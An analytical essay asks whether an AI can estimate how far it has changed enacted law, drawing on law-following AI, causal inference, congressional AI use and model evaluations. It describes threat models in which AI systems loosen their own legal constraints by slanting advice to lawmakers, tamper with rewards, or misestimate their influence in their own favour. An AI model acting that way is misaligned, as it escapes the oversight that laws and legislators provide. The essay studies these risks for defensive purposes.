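# Whether an AI can estimate its own counterfactual influence on enacted law

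## Why an AI would be asked how far it has changed the law

An AI system's counterfactual influence on the law is the difference between current law and what the law would be if the system had never interacted with anyone. Some legal scholars and AI companies want AI systems to obey the law. In a largely separate development, legislators, their staff and lobbyists have begun using the same systems to write it. A system in that position helps make the rules it must follow, which is why its influence matters. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how far any AI has changed an enacted statute, and it is an open question whether an AI, or anyone else, could produce a good one.

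### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. Such an agent works for a person or organisation, its principal. An agent that was only loyal would treat a legal prohibition as one more drawback to weigh, and would break the law whenever its principal stood to gain on balance. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen". A law-following AI would refuse to break the law for its principal. Engineers would not have to translate statutes into code, since current language models can already read legal texts and reason about them with some reliability, and future agents could look up the law and keep track of changes to it. The proposal covers core parts of constitutional and criminal law, leaves open how much other law to include, and lets the agent run some legal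 risk. It is firmest about agents that do the work of government officials.

Part of the appeal of having AI follow the law is legitimacy. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an earlier version of the same article, points out that people can judge legal arguments with less controversy than ethical ones, that legal systems have procedures for settling disputes authoritatively, and that laws in a democracy have a democratic origin. All of this assumes that someone other than the AI produces the law.

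It is often unclear what the law requires, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways in which an agent might decide. It could rely on its own reading of the statutes and cases, but that might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and a readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it could predict how a court would rule and act on the prediction, which ties the agent to a human authority. (The second method has a gap, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.)

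A prediction depends on what the predictor holds fixed. An agent that could bribe the judge could truthfully predict a favourable ruling. So O'Keefe and colleagues ask what an agent may assume "about its own ability to influence the adjudication of legal questions". They would not let it count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the president to grant a pardon. These might sway the outcome of a case, but none seems to bear on whether the conduct was legal.

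O'Keefe and colleagues model the restriction on the "Erie guess", named after *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, a 1938 Supreme Court case. A federal court that hears a dispute between citizens of different states often has to apply state law. Where the state's own decisions leave the answer unclear, the federal court guesses how the state's highest court would rule. It would clearly be improper to base that guess on knowing that the swing justice takes bribes, and they want similar limits on an agent's predictions.

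Their passage concerns courts. Legislation is harder because a statute obtained through influence is still the law. An agent that knows it could bribe a judge can set the bribe aside and ask what an honest judge would decide. But if a legislature adopts an exemption that an AI suggested, an honest judge will apply it. Influence on legislation is also usually proper. Most of the examples in the passage are crimes, whereas suggesting wording to a congressional aide who has asked for it is ordinary help. The pardon is the example closest to legislation, since anyone may lawfully ask for one.

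### How a system could loosen its own constraints

Suppose a statute requires a human to approve every deletion of customer records by an automated system. A company's AI agent complies, which slows its work. Meanwhile, other copies of the same model are answering questions from a legislator's aide, a trade association and several thousand annoyed customers, and in many of these conversations the model mentions that an exemption for routine deletions would be sensible. The legislature adopts one. The agent then deletes records without asking, and no copy of the model has broken a rule. This could happen without the model planning it, through a slight bias in its advice repeated over enough conversations.

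The earlier version of *Law-Following AI* raises the related concern that law-following agents will have strong incentives to find gaps in the law and exploit them before lawmakers can close them. An agent whose advice reaches the drafters could also help create such gaps or keep them open.

AI researchers have studied this problem in abstract form. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, 2021) examines what happens when the system can interfere with the process that produces the reward. A robot that earns points for a clean floor could clean the floor, or it could alter the program that counts the points, which is called reward tampering.

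*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, 2020) treats a subtler version, in which a system learns what it should pursue, for instance from people's instructions, while it is already acting. If the system's actions can change what it learns, the learning process is influenceable. If it can push the learning in a direction it can foresee, the process is also riggable, and the system has a reason to steer its teachers towards giving it a goal that is easy to satisfy.

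A law-following AI that keeps up with new statutes is a learner of this kind, and it learns from the legislature. If, to invent some numbers, a bill to relax some rule has a 30 per cent chance of passing when the AI stays out of the debate and a 45 per cent chance when it answers questions about the bill in its usual manner, then the process is riggable, and the AI's usual answers raise the bill's chance of passing by 15 percentage points. The analogy is imperfect, because the law constrains the AI and does not supply its goals. A looser law helps the AI only where the existing law blocks something its principal wants. But those are the situations that make people want a law-following AI.

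John Nay connected the problem with legislation early, in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He used an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation to judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and, for those it judged relevant, to draft letters asking the bills' sponsors for changes. The system was crude by present standards. Nay saw law as a source of information about what humans want, which could help align AI with them. His longer-term concern was that AI influence on the law could make that information less reliable.

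Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy that could in principle apply to legislation. The system learns from the feedback people would have given if it had followed some safe default policy, and ignores any effect its own behaviour had on the feedback. For legislation, the natural default is the AI's absence, so the AI would be instructed to follow the law as it would stand without the AI. The agent in the invented case would then keep asking for approval, and copies of the model could not help it by promoting the exemption.

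Taken literally, that would be a bad rule. An agent that disregards a statute in force because it suspects that it influenced the statute puts its own judgment above the legislature's, which is close to the unorthodoxy that O'Keefe and colleagues fear. A more plausible, narrower rule would have the agent obey the law in force but decline to use any new permission that the legislature would probably not have granted without the AI. The company that operates the model (its provider) could also use the estimate only as a signal that people should investigate.

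Even the alarm requires an estimate of what the law would have been without the AI, which nobody can look up. In a simulated environment, a programmer can remove the learner and run the program again, but Congress passes each bill only once. If nobody can make the estimate, no agent can carry out the remedy. If the agent makes the estimate and errs in its own favour, it can loosen its constraints again.

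### The channels from AI output to law

The question matters in practice because AI output now reaches legislatures by several routes, most directly through drafting. Both chambers of Congress let members and staff use chatbots for official work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story based on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff use roughly half of them. One Republican aide uses it to write amendments to appropriations bills. House guidance forbids staff to let a chatbot finalise legislation, but most of the staffers the Post asked did not know the rules, and none could name a case of enforcement. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an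 amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Because this text was in the summary, it is not evidence that Claude wrote the amendment.

Some tools exist for the purpose. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, presented a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with the help of a "Byrd Bot". As Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains, the committee built the tool to sift documents and generate legislation that complies with the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate may pass by simple majority in a budget bill. The company FiscalNote sells a product that helps to draft legislation and also forecasts whether bills will pass. It claims clients in all three branches of the federal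 government, as McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

State legislatures may rely on AI more heavily, since many have no rules about it and some legislators have no staff. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, told the Post that she uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that she had used a language model to examine how other states protect the data they hold, and had found a California statute that way. She contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, to ask about its part in such efforts, and then introduced a bill patterned on the California statute. A model can therefore help set the direction of a bill even if it writes none of the text.

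That case already arises as much in advice as in drafting. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. A formal check can stop much of this, though Tuberville's conversations go through none. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, tested AI on bill summaries and found that fewer than 3 per cent of the results met its standards, its director told a House panel in June 2026 (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*, 2026).

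AI can also influence law through lobbyists. Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists giving a committee AI-drafted language that then skips review by the legislature's lawyers, although she knew of no actual instance. Members of the public can also use AI to write to legislators and agencies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, fears a flood of AI-written comments to federal agencies, which must consider public comments when they make rules. Those comments mainly affect regulations, while letters to Congress can affect statutes. AI may both write and sort those letters, since some congressional offices now use it to sort constituent mail. The least direct influence is through voters, whose conversations with a chatbot may change their opinions, then their votes, and much later a law.

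These routes differ from the influence of a popular textbook because one provider can alter the output on all of them at once. The House's Copilot, for instance, does not write criticism of parties or politicians for any office. Providers also have a stake in laws about AI. Priestley considers it a serious risk that a company could shape its model's output to suit its policy interests. However, when she asked a model about the harms of AI, she was surprised to get material that supported the case against AI. One legislator's impression is not enough to establish whether the risk is real.

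### The House Office of the Legislative Counsel

Much of what Congress drafts passes through the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico that AI-drafted text was straining the office. According to Stan's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026), Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office. Four congressional staffers who help with drafting told him that AI use was becoming routine in the House. Outside groups also send in AI-drafted legislation. The claim that the office spends more time repairing such drafts than it would need to write them from scratch comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology.

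Readers could easily draw a stronger conclusion from the office's workload figures than the figures support. Many of them come from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025), which Burke, the head of the office, gave to House appropriators in April 2025.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for legislation, first 60 days of the 118th and 119th Congresses | 3,271 | 5,623 |
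| House bills introduced, same periods | 1,259 | 1,744 |
| House bills introduced, whole 114th and 118th Congresses | 6,536 | 10,564 |
| Amendments the office prepared, whole 114th and 118th Congresses | 14,682 | 21,484 |

In that statement, Burke mentions AI only as something the office is trying to understand, and he does not credit chatbots with the 72 per cent rise in requests from one Congress to the next. The House had already reached 9,709 bills in the 117th Congress, which was nearly over when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About four-fifths of the growth since the 114th therefore came before chatbots could have had much effect. The jump in early 2025 coincided with a new president and one party's control of both chambers, which could raise demand for bills even without AI.

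Burke's testimony is more useful as evidence that most drafted text never becomes law. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, nearly three for every one that members introduced. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the defence bill for 2025, and the House agreed to 338. A model's contribution to a first draft is therefore weak evidence that it affected a statute. However, not all drafts get the same scrutiny. The office has set up a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. The lawyers who do review drafts have less experience than their predecessors. Stan reports later figures from Burke showing that 58 per cent of the office's 78 attorneys have served for less than ten years.

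### The estimator's tasks

An estimator must first define the quantity, because "without the AI" could mean without one model or without all of them, and the answers may differ greatly. The estimator then needs records of which conversations reached someone who could affect a law, and of what the model told them. The next step is to search bills and statutes for text that a model wrote. This search misses cases like Priestley's, so the estimator must also work up from the effect of single conversations on the people who had them to the effect on a vote. To check that reasoning, the estimator can compare places that used the AI with places that did not, or a provider can randomly withhold the AI or vary its behaviour. Someone must then examine whether the resulting figure errs in the direction that suits the AI or its provider. The answer helps with the last task, deciding who should make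 the estimate at all.

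## Fixing what is to be estimated

Suppose a state requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and a 40-seat legislative chamber votes on a bill to narrow this duty to incidents in which someone is hurt. The bill passes by 21 votes to 19. A tie would have defeated it. Assume for simplicity that the bill becomes law once this chamber passes it. In the months before the vote, legislators, aides, lobbyists and voters talked about the bill with AI systems. Even in this example, which leaves out most of what makes real legislation complicated, an estimator has to settle several things before the question "did the AI change the law?" has an answer.

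Epidemiologists use potential outcomes to ask the same sort of question about drugs and diseases. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) lists the elements: a subject, at least two actions that could have happened, and an outcome measurable afterwards. Here the subject is the state. Let the outcome Y be 1 if the state narrows the duty and 0 if it does not. Y(1) is the outcome if AI systems discuss the bill with people, and Y(0) is the outcome if they do not. The AI's effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The vote shows that Y(1) = 1. Nobody can observe Y(0), because the discussions took place, so the estimator has to infer it.

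An effect in this sense compares two actions and has no meaning until someone names both. Greenland's example is that smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, but prevents it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, a model that recommends a modest narrowing of the duty may loosen the law compared with saying nothing, but tighten it compared with a rival model that recommends repeal.

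### Whose influence, and compared with what

"The AI" could be one running conversation (an instance), the trained model that all its instances share, the provider, or all AI systems. The instance suits the study of a particular exchange, since it has one transcript. The model is a better unit for questions about bias, because its instances share whatever slant training gave it. The provider is the natural unit for accountability, because it controls all of its models and their instances. Providers also employ human lobbyists, whose influence the estimator must exclude. Estimating how far AI in general is loosening the rules on AI requires taking all AI systems together, but no single company holds the records for that or could act on the result alone.

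Most people probably have in mind a baseline with no AI at all. Taken literally, that baseline fails in the invented case, because a world without AI has no AI incidents and no duty to narrow. The estimator has to say how the AI disappears. Greenland makes this point with a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. "Without the lung cancer" could mean that he never started smoking, in which case he would probably have avoided other diseases too and might have lived much longer. It could also mean that a new chemotherapy cured the cancer, in which case a heart attack might have killed him soon afterwards. For legislation, the sensible reading is that AI systems exist and do their other work, but do not discuss the law with anyone who could affect it.

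The estimator must also choose when the chatbots' imagined silence begins. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) studies what-if questions about sequences of decisions, such as a course of medical treatment. The further the imagined course departs from the real one, the less can be inferred about it from the patient's record, until the answer is only a forecast for patients in general. Similarly, if chatbots had kept out of politics since 2022, the chamber might have other members and bills by now, and the estimator could infer almost nothing about that world from the 21–19 roll call. If they had fallen silent a month before the vote, the roll call would be very informative, but the estimate would miss any part they played in getting the bill onto the agenda.

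AI safety researchers faced similar choices when they tried to build systems that do a task without disturbing anything else, since "disturbing" also needs a baseline. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three such baselines.

- The starting state is the world as it was when someone switched the AI on. For law, this would be the statute book on launch day. Every later amendment would then count as a disturbance, whoever passed it, and an AI that tried to minimise disturbance would have a reason to obstruct the legislature.
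- Initial inaction is the world in which the AI never acted. This fits the question about statutes best, but it goes wrong if the AI acts on the answer. An AI that had helped to narrow the duty could reduce its measured influence by campaigning to restore it, even after companies and regulators had adapted to the new rule.
- Future inaction is the world in which the AI does nothing from now on. This suits a model deciding whether to answer the next question about a bill. It is no help with a statute already in force.

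*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a stepwise variant that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. A model that slightly influences thousands of people could score close to zero at every step and still change the law.

None of these baselines yields a single world. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated environment for testing side effects, small random differences grow, so two runs without the agent can end differently. The baseline is therefore the spread of results from many such runs. Similarly, for a close vote, the best available answer about Y(0) will be a probability that the bill would have passed.

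Narrower baselines produce estimates that a provider can use more directly. A comparison with an earlier version of the same model isolates what an update changed, and it is easy to make because the provider can put the same questions to both versions. However, any slant the versions share cancels out, so the comparison leaves out that slant's influence on the law.

Comparing an AI with a rival's model is like testing a drug against an established drug instead of a placebo. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, points out that the two kinds of trial estimate different effects. The rival's model is a realistic baseline, because an aide who could not use one chatbot would probably open another. But with this baseline, the AI's estimated influence is zero whenever the rival would have offered the same advice, however much that advice changed the law.

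The remaining option is the same model with one behaviour removed, so that it still writes code but declines legal and political work. A provider could do this, and Greenland argues that policy should rest on the effects of feasible actions. Users could still turn to a rival, a search engine or a colleague, so the estimate counts only the help they could not replace. It is hard to decide what counts as political work. Representative Flood's question about who was buying homes looked like a request for business data, but it served a housing bill.

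In the invented case, the bill might have failed if no AI system had discussed it, failed with last year's model, and passed with a rival's. Depending on the baseline, an estimator could truthfully report that the AI changed the law or that it did not. For the worry about a law-following AI, the baseline should be silence by all AI systems, because an AI bound by the duty gains when the duty is narrowed, whichever model caused it. A provider deciding how its own model should behave needs a baseline in which that model declines to discuss the bill.

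### Which outcome

Enactment is the easiest outcome to check, but AI advice often concerns the wording of a bill that would pass anyway. If the chamber had been writing the reporting duty for the first time, it might have enacted one with or without AI, and the AI might have affected only whether the duty covered near misses. An estimator who compared only enactment would then find no influence. Wording is harder to compare because someone has to judge which differences matter, but it can be graded, for example as no duty, a narrow duty or a full duty. The standard formulas for the probability that one thing caused another assume two possible outcomes and two possible treatments. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends them to more than two of each, so an estimator could handle grades of wording and several baselines together.

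An AI can also change when a law is enacted. Höfler notes that courts count an exposure as a cause whether the harm would otherwise have happened later or never. He distinguishes cases in which exposure brings a disease forward from "all-or-none" cases, in which the person would otherwise have escaped it, and warns that the usual statistics can understate causation when many cases are of the first kind. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives the example of a person who dies during a study but, without the exposure, would have died later in the same study. The count of deaths at the end is the same either way. Similarly, if AI brings the narrowing forward from 2029 to 2027, an estimator who counts enactments up to 2030 will record no effect, even though agents will have worked under a looser rule for two years.

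The definition should also cover bills that fail, because counterfactual influence compares the whole of the law in two worlds, including what is absent from it. If a bill to extend the reporting duty fails because AI systems supplied its opponents with good arguments, the law is looser than it would have been, and there is no new statute to examine. A system that gains from loose rules gains as much from this as from an exemption. An estimator who starts from the list of enacted statutes will miss this influence. Failed bills are much harder to study, since there are so many of them and most would have failed anyway.

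### The average effect and the single statute

Suppose next that the estimator has excellent data. Comparable chambers enact 30 per cent of bills like this one when they use AI heavily and 20 per cent when they do not, and which chambers use AI heavily is as good as random. (These numbers are invented too.) The average effect of heavy AI use is then 10 percentage points. That may be all a provider needs to know to decide whether to change its model's behaviour. But an agent deciding whether to use a new permission needs to know whether AI caused this particular statute, which the average effect does not establish.

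The quantity it needs is the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an event would not have occurred without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. For legislation, it is the probability that an enacted bill would have failed without AI, given that AI systems had discussed it. Write p₁ for the enactment rate with heavy AI use and p₀ for the rate without. If exposure is as good as random, Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity (PN) lies within these limits:

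max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With the invented rates, the lower limit is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30, or 1/3, and the upper limit is 0.30 / 0.30, or 1. The limits differ because the same data fit two very different ways of sorting 100 bills by what would happen to each in both worlds.

| What would happen to the bill | AI never prevents a bill | AI prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
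| Passes with or without AI | 20 | 0 |
| Passes only with AI | 10 | 30 |
| Passes only without AI | 0 | 20 |
| Fails with or without AI | 70 | 50 |
| Probability of necessity | 10/30 = 1/3 | 30/30 = 1 |

In both columns 30 bills pass with AI and 20 without. In the middle column AI adds 10 bills to the 20 that would have passed anyway. In the right-hand column it replaces those 20 with a different 30, so every bill that passes does so because of AI. A randomised experiment of any size would show only the totals, because no chamber votes on the same bill both with and without AI.

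The probability equals 1/3 only if AI never prevents a bill that would otherwise pass, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call "no prevention". The assumption might be reasonable for a poison, which rarely prevents a death, but it is hard to defend for legislation, because the same chatbot that drafts a sponsor's amendment can help an opponent find the flaw in it. Without this assumption, 1/3 is only the lowest value that fits the data, so anyone who quotes it as the share of these laws due to AI is assuming no prevention.

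Of the 70 bills in the table that fail with AI, between 0 and 20 would have passed without it, so the probability that AI caused a given bill's failure is between 0 and 2/7.

All of this assumes that exposure is as good as random. If the chambers that use AI heavily also favour such bills more, and would have enacted 28 per cent of them without AI, the lower limit falls from 1/3 to (0.30 − 0.28) / 0.30, or 1/15.

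Under the rule discussed earlier, an agent declines a new permission that the legislature would probably not have granted without AI. If "probably" means a probability above one half, a range from 1/3 to 1 does not settle whether the agent should decline. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half if exposure is as good as random. Here AI raises the enactment rate by a factor of only 1.5, so the outcome would depend on the burden of proof. The agent would keep the permission if giving it up requires showing that AI's role was more likely than not, and would give it up if keeping it requires showing that AI's role was unlikely.

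Knowing background facts, such as the kind of bill, can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter limits from such facts. Suppose the leadership backs half of the 100 bills. Backed bills pass 50 per cent of the time with AI and 40 per cent without, and the others pass 10 per cent of the time with AI and never without. The overall rates are still 30 and 20 per cent. If an unbacked bill passes after heavy AI use, the probability of necessity is 1, because such bills never pass without it. For a backed bill, the range widens to between 1/5 and 1.

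Evidence that the model suggested the clause, the aide copied it, the sponsor adopted it and the committee kept it may do little to show that the clause would not have been enacted without the model. In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) worked out how much evidence of this kind can prove. In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, and the probability that the medicine is the reason lies between 0.5 and 1. Evidence that every intermediate step went as expected, along an arbitrarily long chain of similar steps, may raise the lower bound only to 0.58, because each step could also have happened without the one before it.

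Some chains are more informative. If only a prescription could have got Ann the medicine, and the medicine cures any child who would otherwise be ill, then learning that she took it fixes the probability at 2/3. Evidence that the chain broke can bring the probability down to 0. Evidence about the chain is therefore better at ruling out an AI's influence than at establishing it. If the clause was already in the sponsor's draft before anyone consulted a model, the model did not put it there. But even if the clause appears an hour after a model suggested it, the sponsor might still have thought of it the next day.

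Researchers continue to tighten these limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), for instance, does so by using partial knowledge of what causes what. But *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), which concerns lawsuits over harmful drugs, warns that even the best possible data on average effects give only a range for a single case, and that imperfect data add statistical error to that range.

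### When several models would have done the same

In a variant of the 21–19 vote example, the narrowing clause came from an AI. The sponsor's aides had consulted models from three providers, and each model suggested the clause. Any one suggestion would have been enough, but without any of them, nobody would have thought of the clause and the duty would have stayed as it was. Each provider asks what would have happened without its own model, and finds that the other two would have suggested the clause and the law would be the same. All three therefore truthfully report zero influence, although the law would have been different if none of the models had suggested the clause.

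*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this kind of overdetermination with 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects that many others will overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference. Each is therefore nearly blameless individually, although the group is clearly to blame.

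It is an open question how often rival models would suggest the same clause. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models' answers to open-ended questions are 71 to 82 per cent similar in meaning on average, by its measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it unproven, partly because answers to the same question score as similar even when they express different ideas. However, they agree that models can have a strong favourite. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5 per cent of the answers involved a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Overdetermination only requires most models to suggest the same clause when someone asks how to lighten a reporting duty, even if their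 answers are not alike in general.

Other findings suggest that this could happen in policy work. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four departed from the real budgets in similar ways, and Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, had a correlation of 0.99 for Spain. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers pick out of texts. On its scale, agreement was 0.040 between two human readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026.

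*DOCKET* (2026) compared AI comments on proposed US regulations with comments people submitted. It found that people concentrate on a few provisions, while models spread their attention evenly. Several models might therefore all comment on an obscure provision that hardly anyone noticed, but they would not necessarily say the same thing. A direct test would be to give rival models the same bill to amend and count how often they propose the same clause.

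One way to keep the influence from vanishing is to divide it up, as Friedenberg and Halpern do with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. The formula averages what each model adds when the three join the debate one at a time, across every possible order. In each of the six orders, the first model changes the law and the other two add nothing. Each model comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets a share of 1/3. The Shapley value is the only method of division in which the shares add up to the whole effect, identical contributors get identical shares, and a contributor that adds more to every possible group never gets less.

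An equal split prevents the providers from all disclaiming a change they jointly made, but it does not show what would happen if one of them withdrew its model. Suppose instead that the clause had needed all three models, one to think of it, one to draft it and one to persuade the sponsor. Removing any one would then restore the old law, so each has full counterfactual influence, yet each still gets 1/3. The Shapley value therefore gives a redundant contributor the same share as an indispensable one.

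The share also depends on who counts as a contributor. If one provider offers two models and the estimator counts models, there are four shares of 1/4 and that provider gets half. Counting legislators changes the result even more. The bill passed 21 to 19, so it needed all 21 supporters. If they count as contributors alongside the three interchangeable models, a model gets credit only in orders where all 21 legislators come before it and the other two models come after it. The three models' combined share then drops from the whole effect to 1/2,024 of it. A provider could use that figure to play down its influence, and nothing in the formula rules it out. The estimator therefore has to decide before calculating whether to divide responsibility among AI systems or among everyone involved.

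Friedenberg and Halpern measure blame, which depends on more than influence. Their formula lowers the blame on a group whose members could have coordinated only with great difficulty, as might be true of three competing companies. Blame also depends on what each member believed. In one of their examples, a seven-person committee votes down a bill. A member who thought each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes gets a blame score of 0.073. If she thought the chance was 40 per cent, her score is 0.125 for the same vote.

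Some writers reject such divisions. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which no one can divide among the ingredients. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports another objection, that whoever contributes most to a joint task may receive the most blame. Neither objection affects the simpler question of what the law would be without the whole group of models. A law-following agent should ask that question, and the Shapley value is better reserved for deciding which provider should be held responsible for the result.

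Overdetermination also arises within a single model, and probably more easily. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models in 13 languages and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.750 for answers from different models. If four of the sponsor's aides had each asked the same model about the bill, all four conversations might well have produced the clause, and deleting any one of them would not have kept it out of the bill.

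How much one conversation matters also depends on the margin. If the bill passed 21 to 19, a conversation that won over one legislator changed the law by itself. If it passed 22 to 18 and two legislators were won over in separate conversations, neither conversation was necessary, but without both the bill would have tied and failed. Estimating how persuasive conversations translate into votes is a further problem. If a safeguard relied on each instance to report whether its own conversation had changed the law, every instance could truthfully answer "no" even though the model as a whole had rewritten the duty. An estimator therefore has to remove all the model's instances from the counterfactual together, along with rivals' instances where they give the same advice.

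## What an AI can see of its own influence and what its logs must add

Before an estimator can remove all of a model's instances from the counterfactual, someone has to know what those instances told people. A single instance can contribute little to this because it usually has access to only one conversation, seldom knows who the user is, and gets no report of what the user does afterwards. For example, a student or a shopkeeper could ask a chatbot why small British firms have been slow to adopt AI. In one real case, the cabinet minister responsible for AI asked this, and nothing in the wording showed who was asking.

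Some chatbots can draw on a user's earlier conversations. This helps if an aide comes back a week later and mentions that the sponsor liked the clause, but those conversations include only what that one user chooses to mention. An instance with a search tool can also look up the bill, its amendments and the roll call. In the invented case of the 40-seat chamber, it could discover that the legislature had enacted a clause close to the one it suggested. It still could not find out whether the aide already had the idea, whether a trade association had sent in the same wording, or what other instances had told the other legislators. An AI agent that works inside an office's email and documents can observe more, since it may send its draft to the committee itself, but it still cannot observe what would have happened without its advice.

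### How well models judge policy counterfactuals

One could ask the model what would have happened without its involvement. Nobody seems to have tested models on their own influence over statutes, but researchers have tested two related skills.

The closer of the two is judging what a policy changed. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), the independent researcher Yanjie He gave four models 40 questions about policies whose effects economists and social scientists had already measured, using randomised trials or methods that imitate them. One question concerned day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late, after which lateness increased. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers.

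The models were right 79.6 per cent of the time, but the easier questions raised the average. They scored 98.7 per cent on the 14 cases that needed only a yes or no. On the 26 cases where they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they scored 69.3 per cent, while guessing would have scored about 33. Scores on these harder cases ranged from 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 51.7 for GPT-4.1.

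He also sorted the cases by whether the finding would surprise an informed layperson. On the three-way questions, asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points where the finding was what people expect, but by only 13.8 points where it was the opposite. The two hardest cases were both surprises: the day-care fines (39 per cent) and a finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime (38 per cent). Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the surprising three-way cases only from 69 to 71.9 per cent, so a model that was wrong once usually repeated the same error. The evidence about intuition is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because across all prompts the models did as well on the surprising three-way cases as on the expected ones, where they scored 68.2 per cent.

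Two of the prompts are worrying for anyone who wants an AI to assess its own influence. Accuracy on the three-way questions fell from 72 per cent with the plain question to 34.2 per cent when the prompt included an invented consensus of analysts that the policy had had no effect. It fell to 53.3 per cent when the prompt described the model as an experienced econometrician, and 65 per cent of the errors were answers of "no significant change". A provider that told its model to answer as an expert, and mentioned that the company's analysts had found no influence, might well get the same finding from the model. Accuracy was 93 to 94 per cent when the models had to list causes and confounders before answering.

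These figures probably overstate how well the same models would estimate their own influence. He chose prominent studies that were probably in the models' training data, although the models did no better on the more heavily cited ones. No study exists of a model's own effect on a statute, so the model could not draw on one from training. The models also had to give only the direction of each effect, whereas the probability of necessity depends on the effect's size.

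The other skill is forecasting. An estimator could ask a model how likely a bill was to pass with the AI's involvement and without it, and subtract. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can forecast the fate of AI policies. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on policies that passed and the accuracy on policies that failed, so a forecaster who always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because so few bills pass. Congress enacted 14 of the 558 AI-related federal bills in the records the researchers checked, so predicting failure every time would have been right about 97 per cent of the time.

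The main forecaster was GPT-3.5, an old model chosen because its training ended in September 2021. It scored 0.80 from a bill's name and summary, and 0.89 when the prompt added the events that led up to the bill. However, a rule that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86, and the summaries revealed the outcome of most US bills. When GPT-3.5 and two newer models judged 329 US bills by title alone, they scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

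Stronger models might do better, but it is hard to test them on past bills because their training data already includes the outcomes. Even GPT-3.5 produced four of six facts from after its supposed cutoff. Le and colleagues have therefore stored 68 forecasts about pending measures, which they plan to score once the current Congress ends in January 2027. This method can't test counterfactual estimates, because nobody will ever observe what would have happened without the AI.

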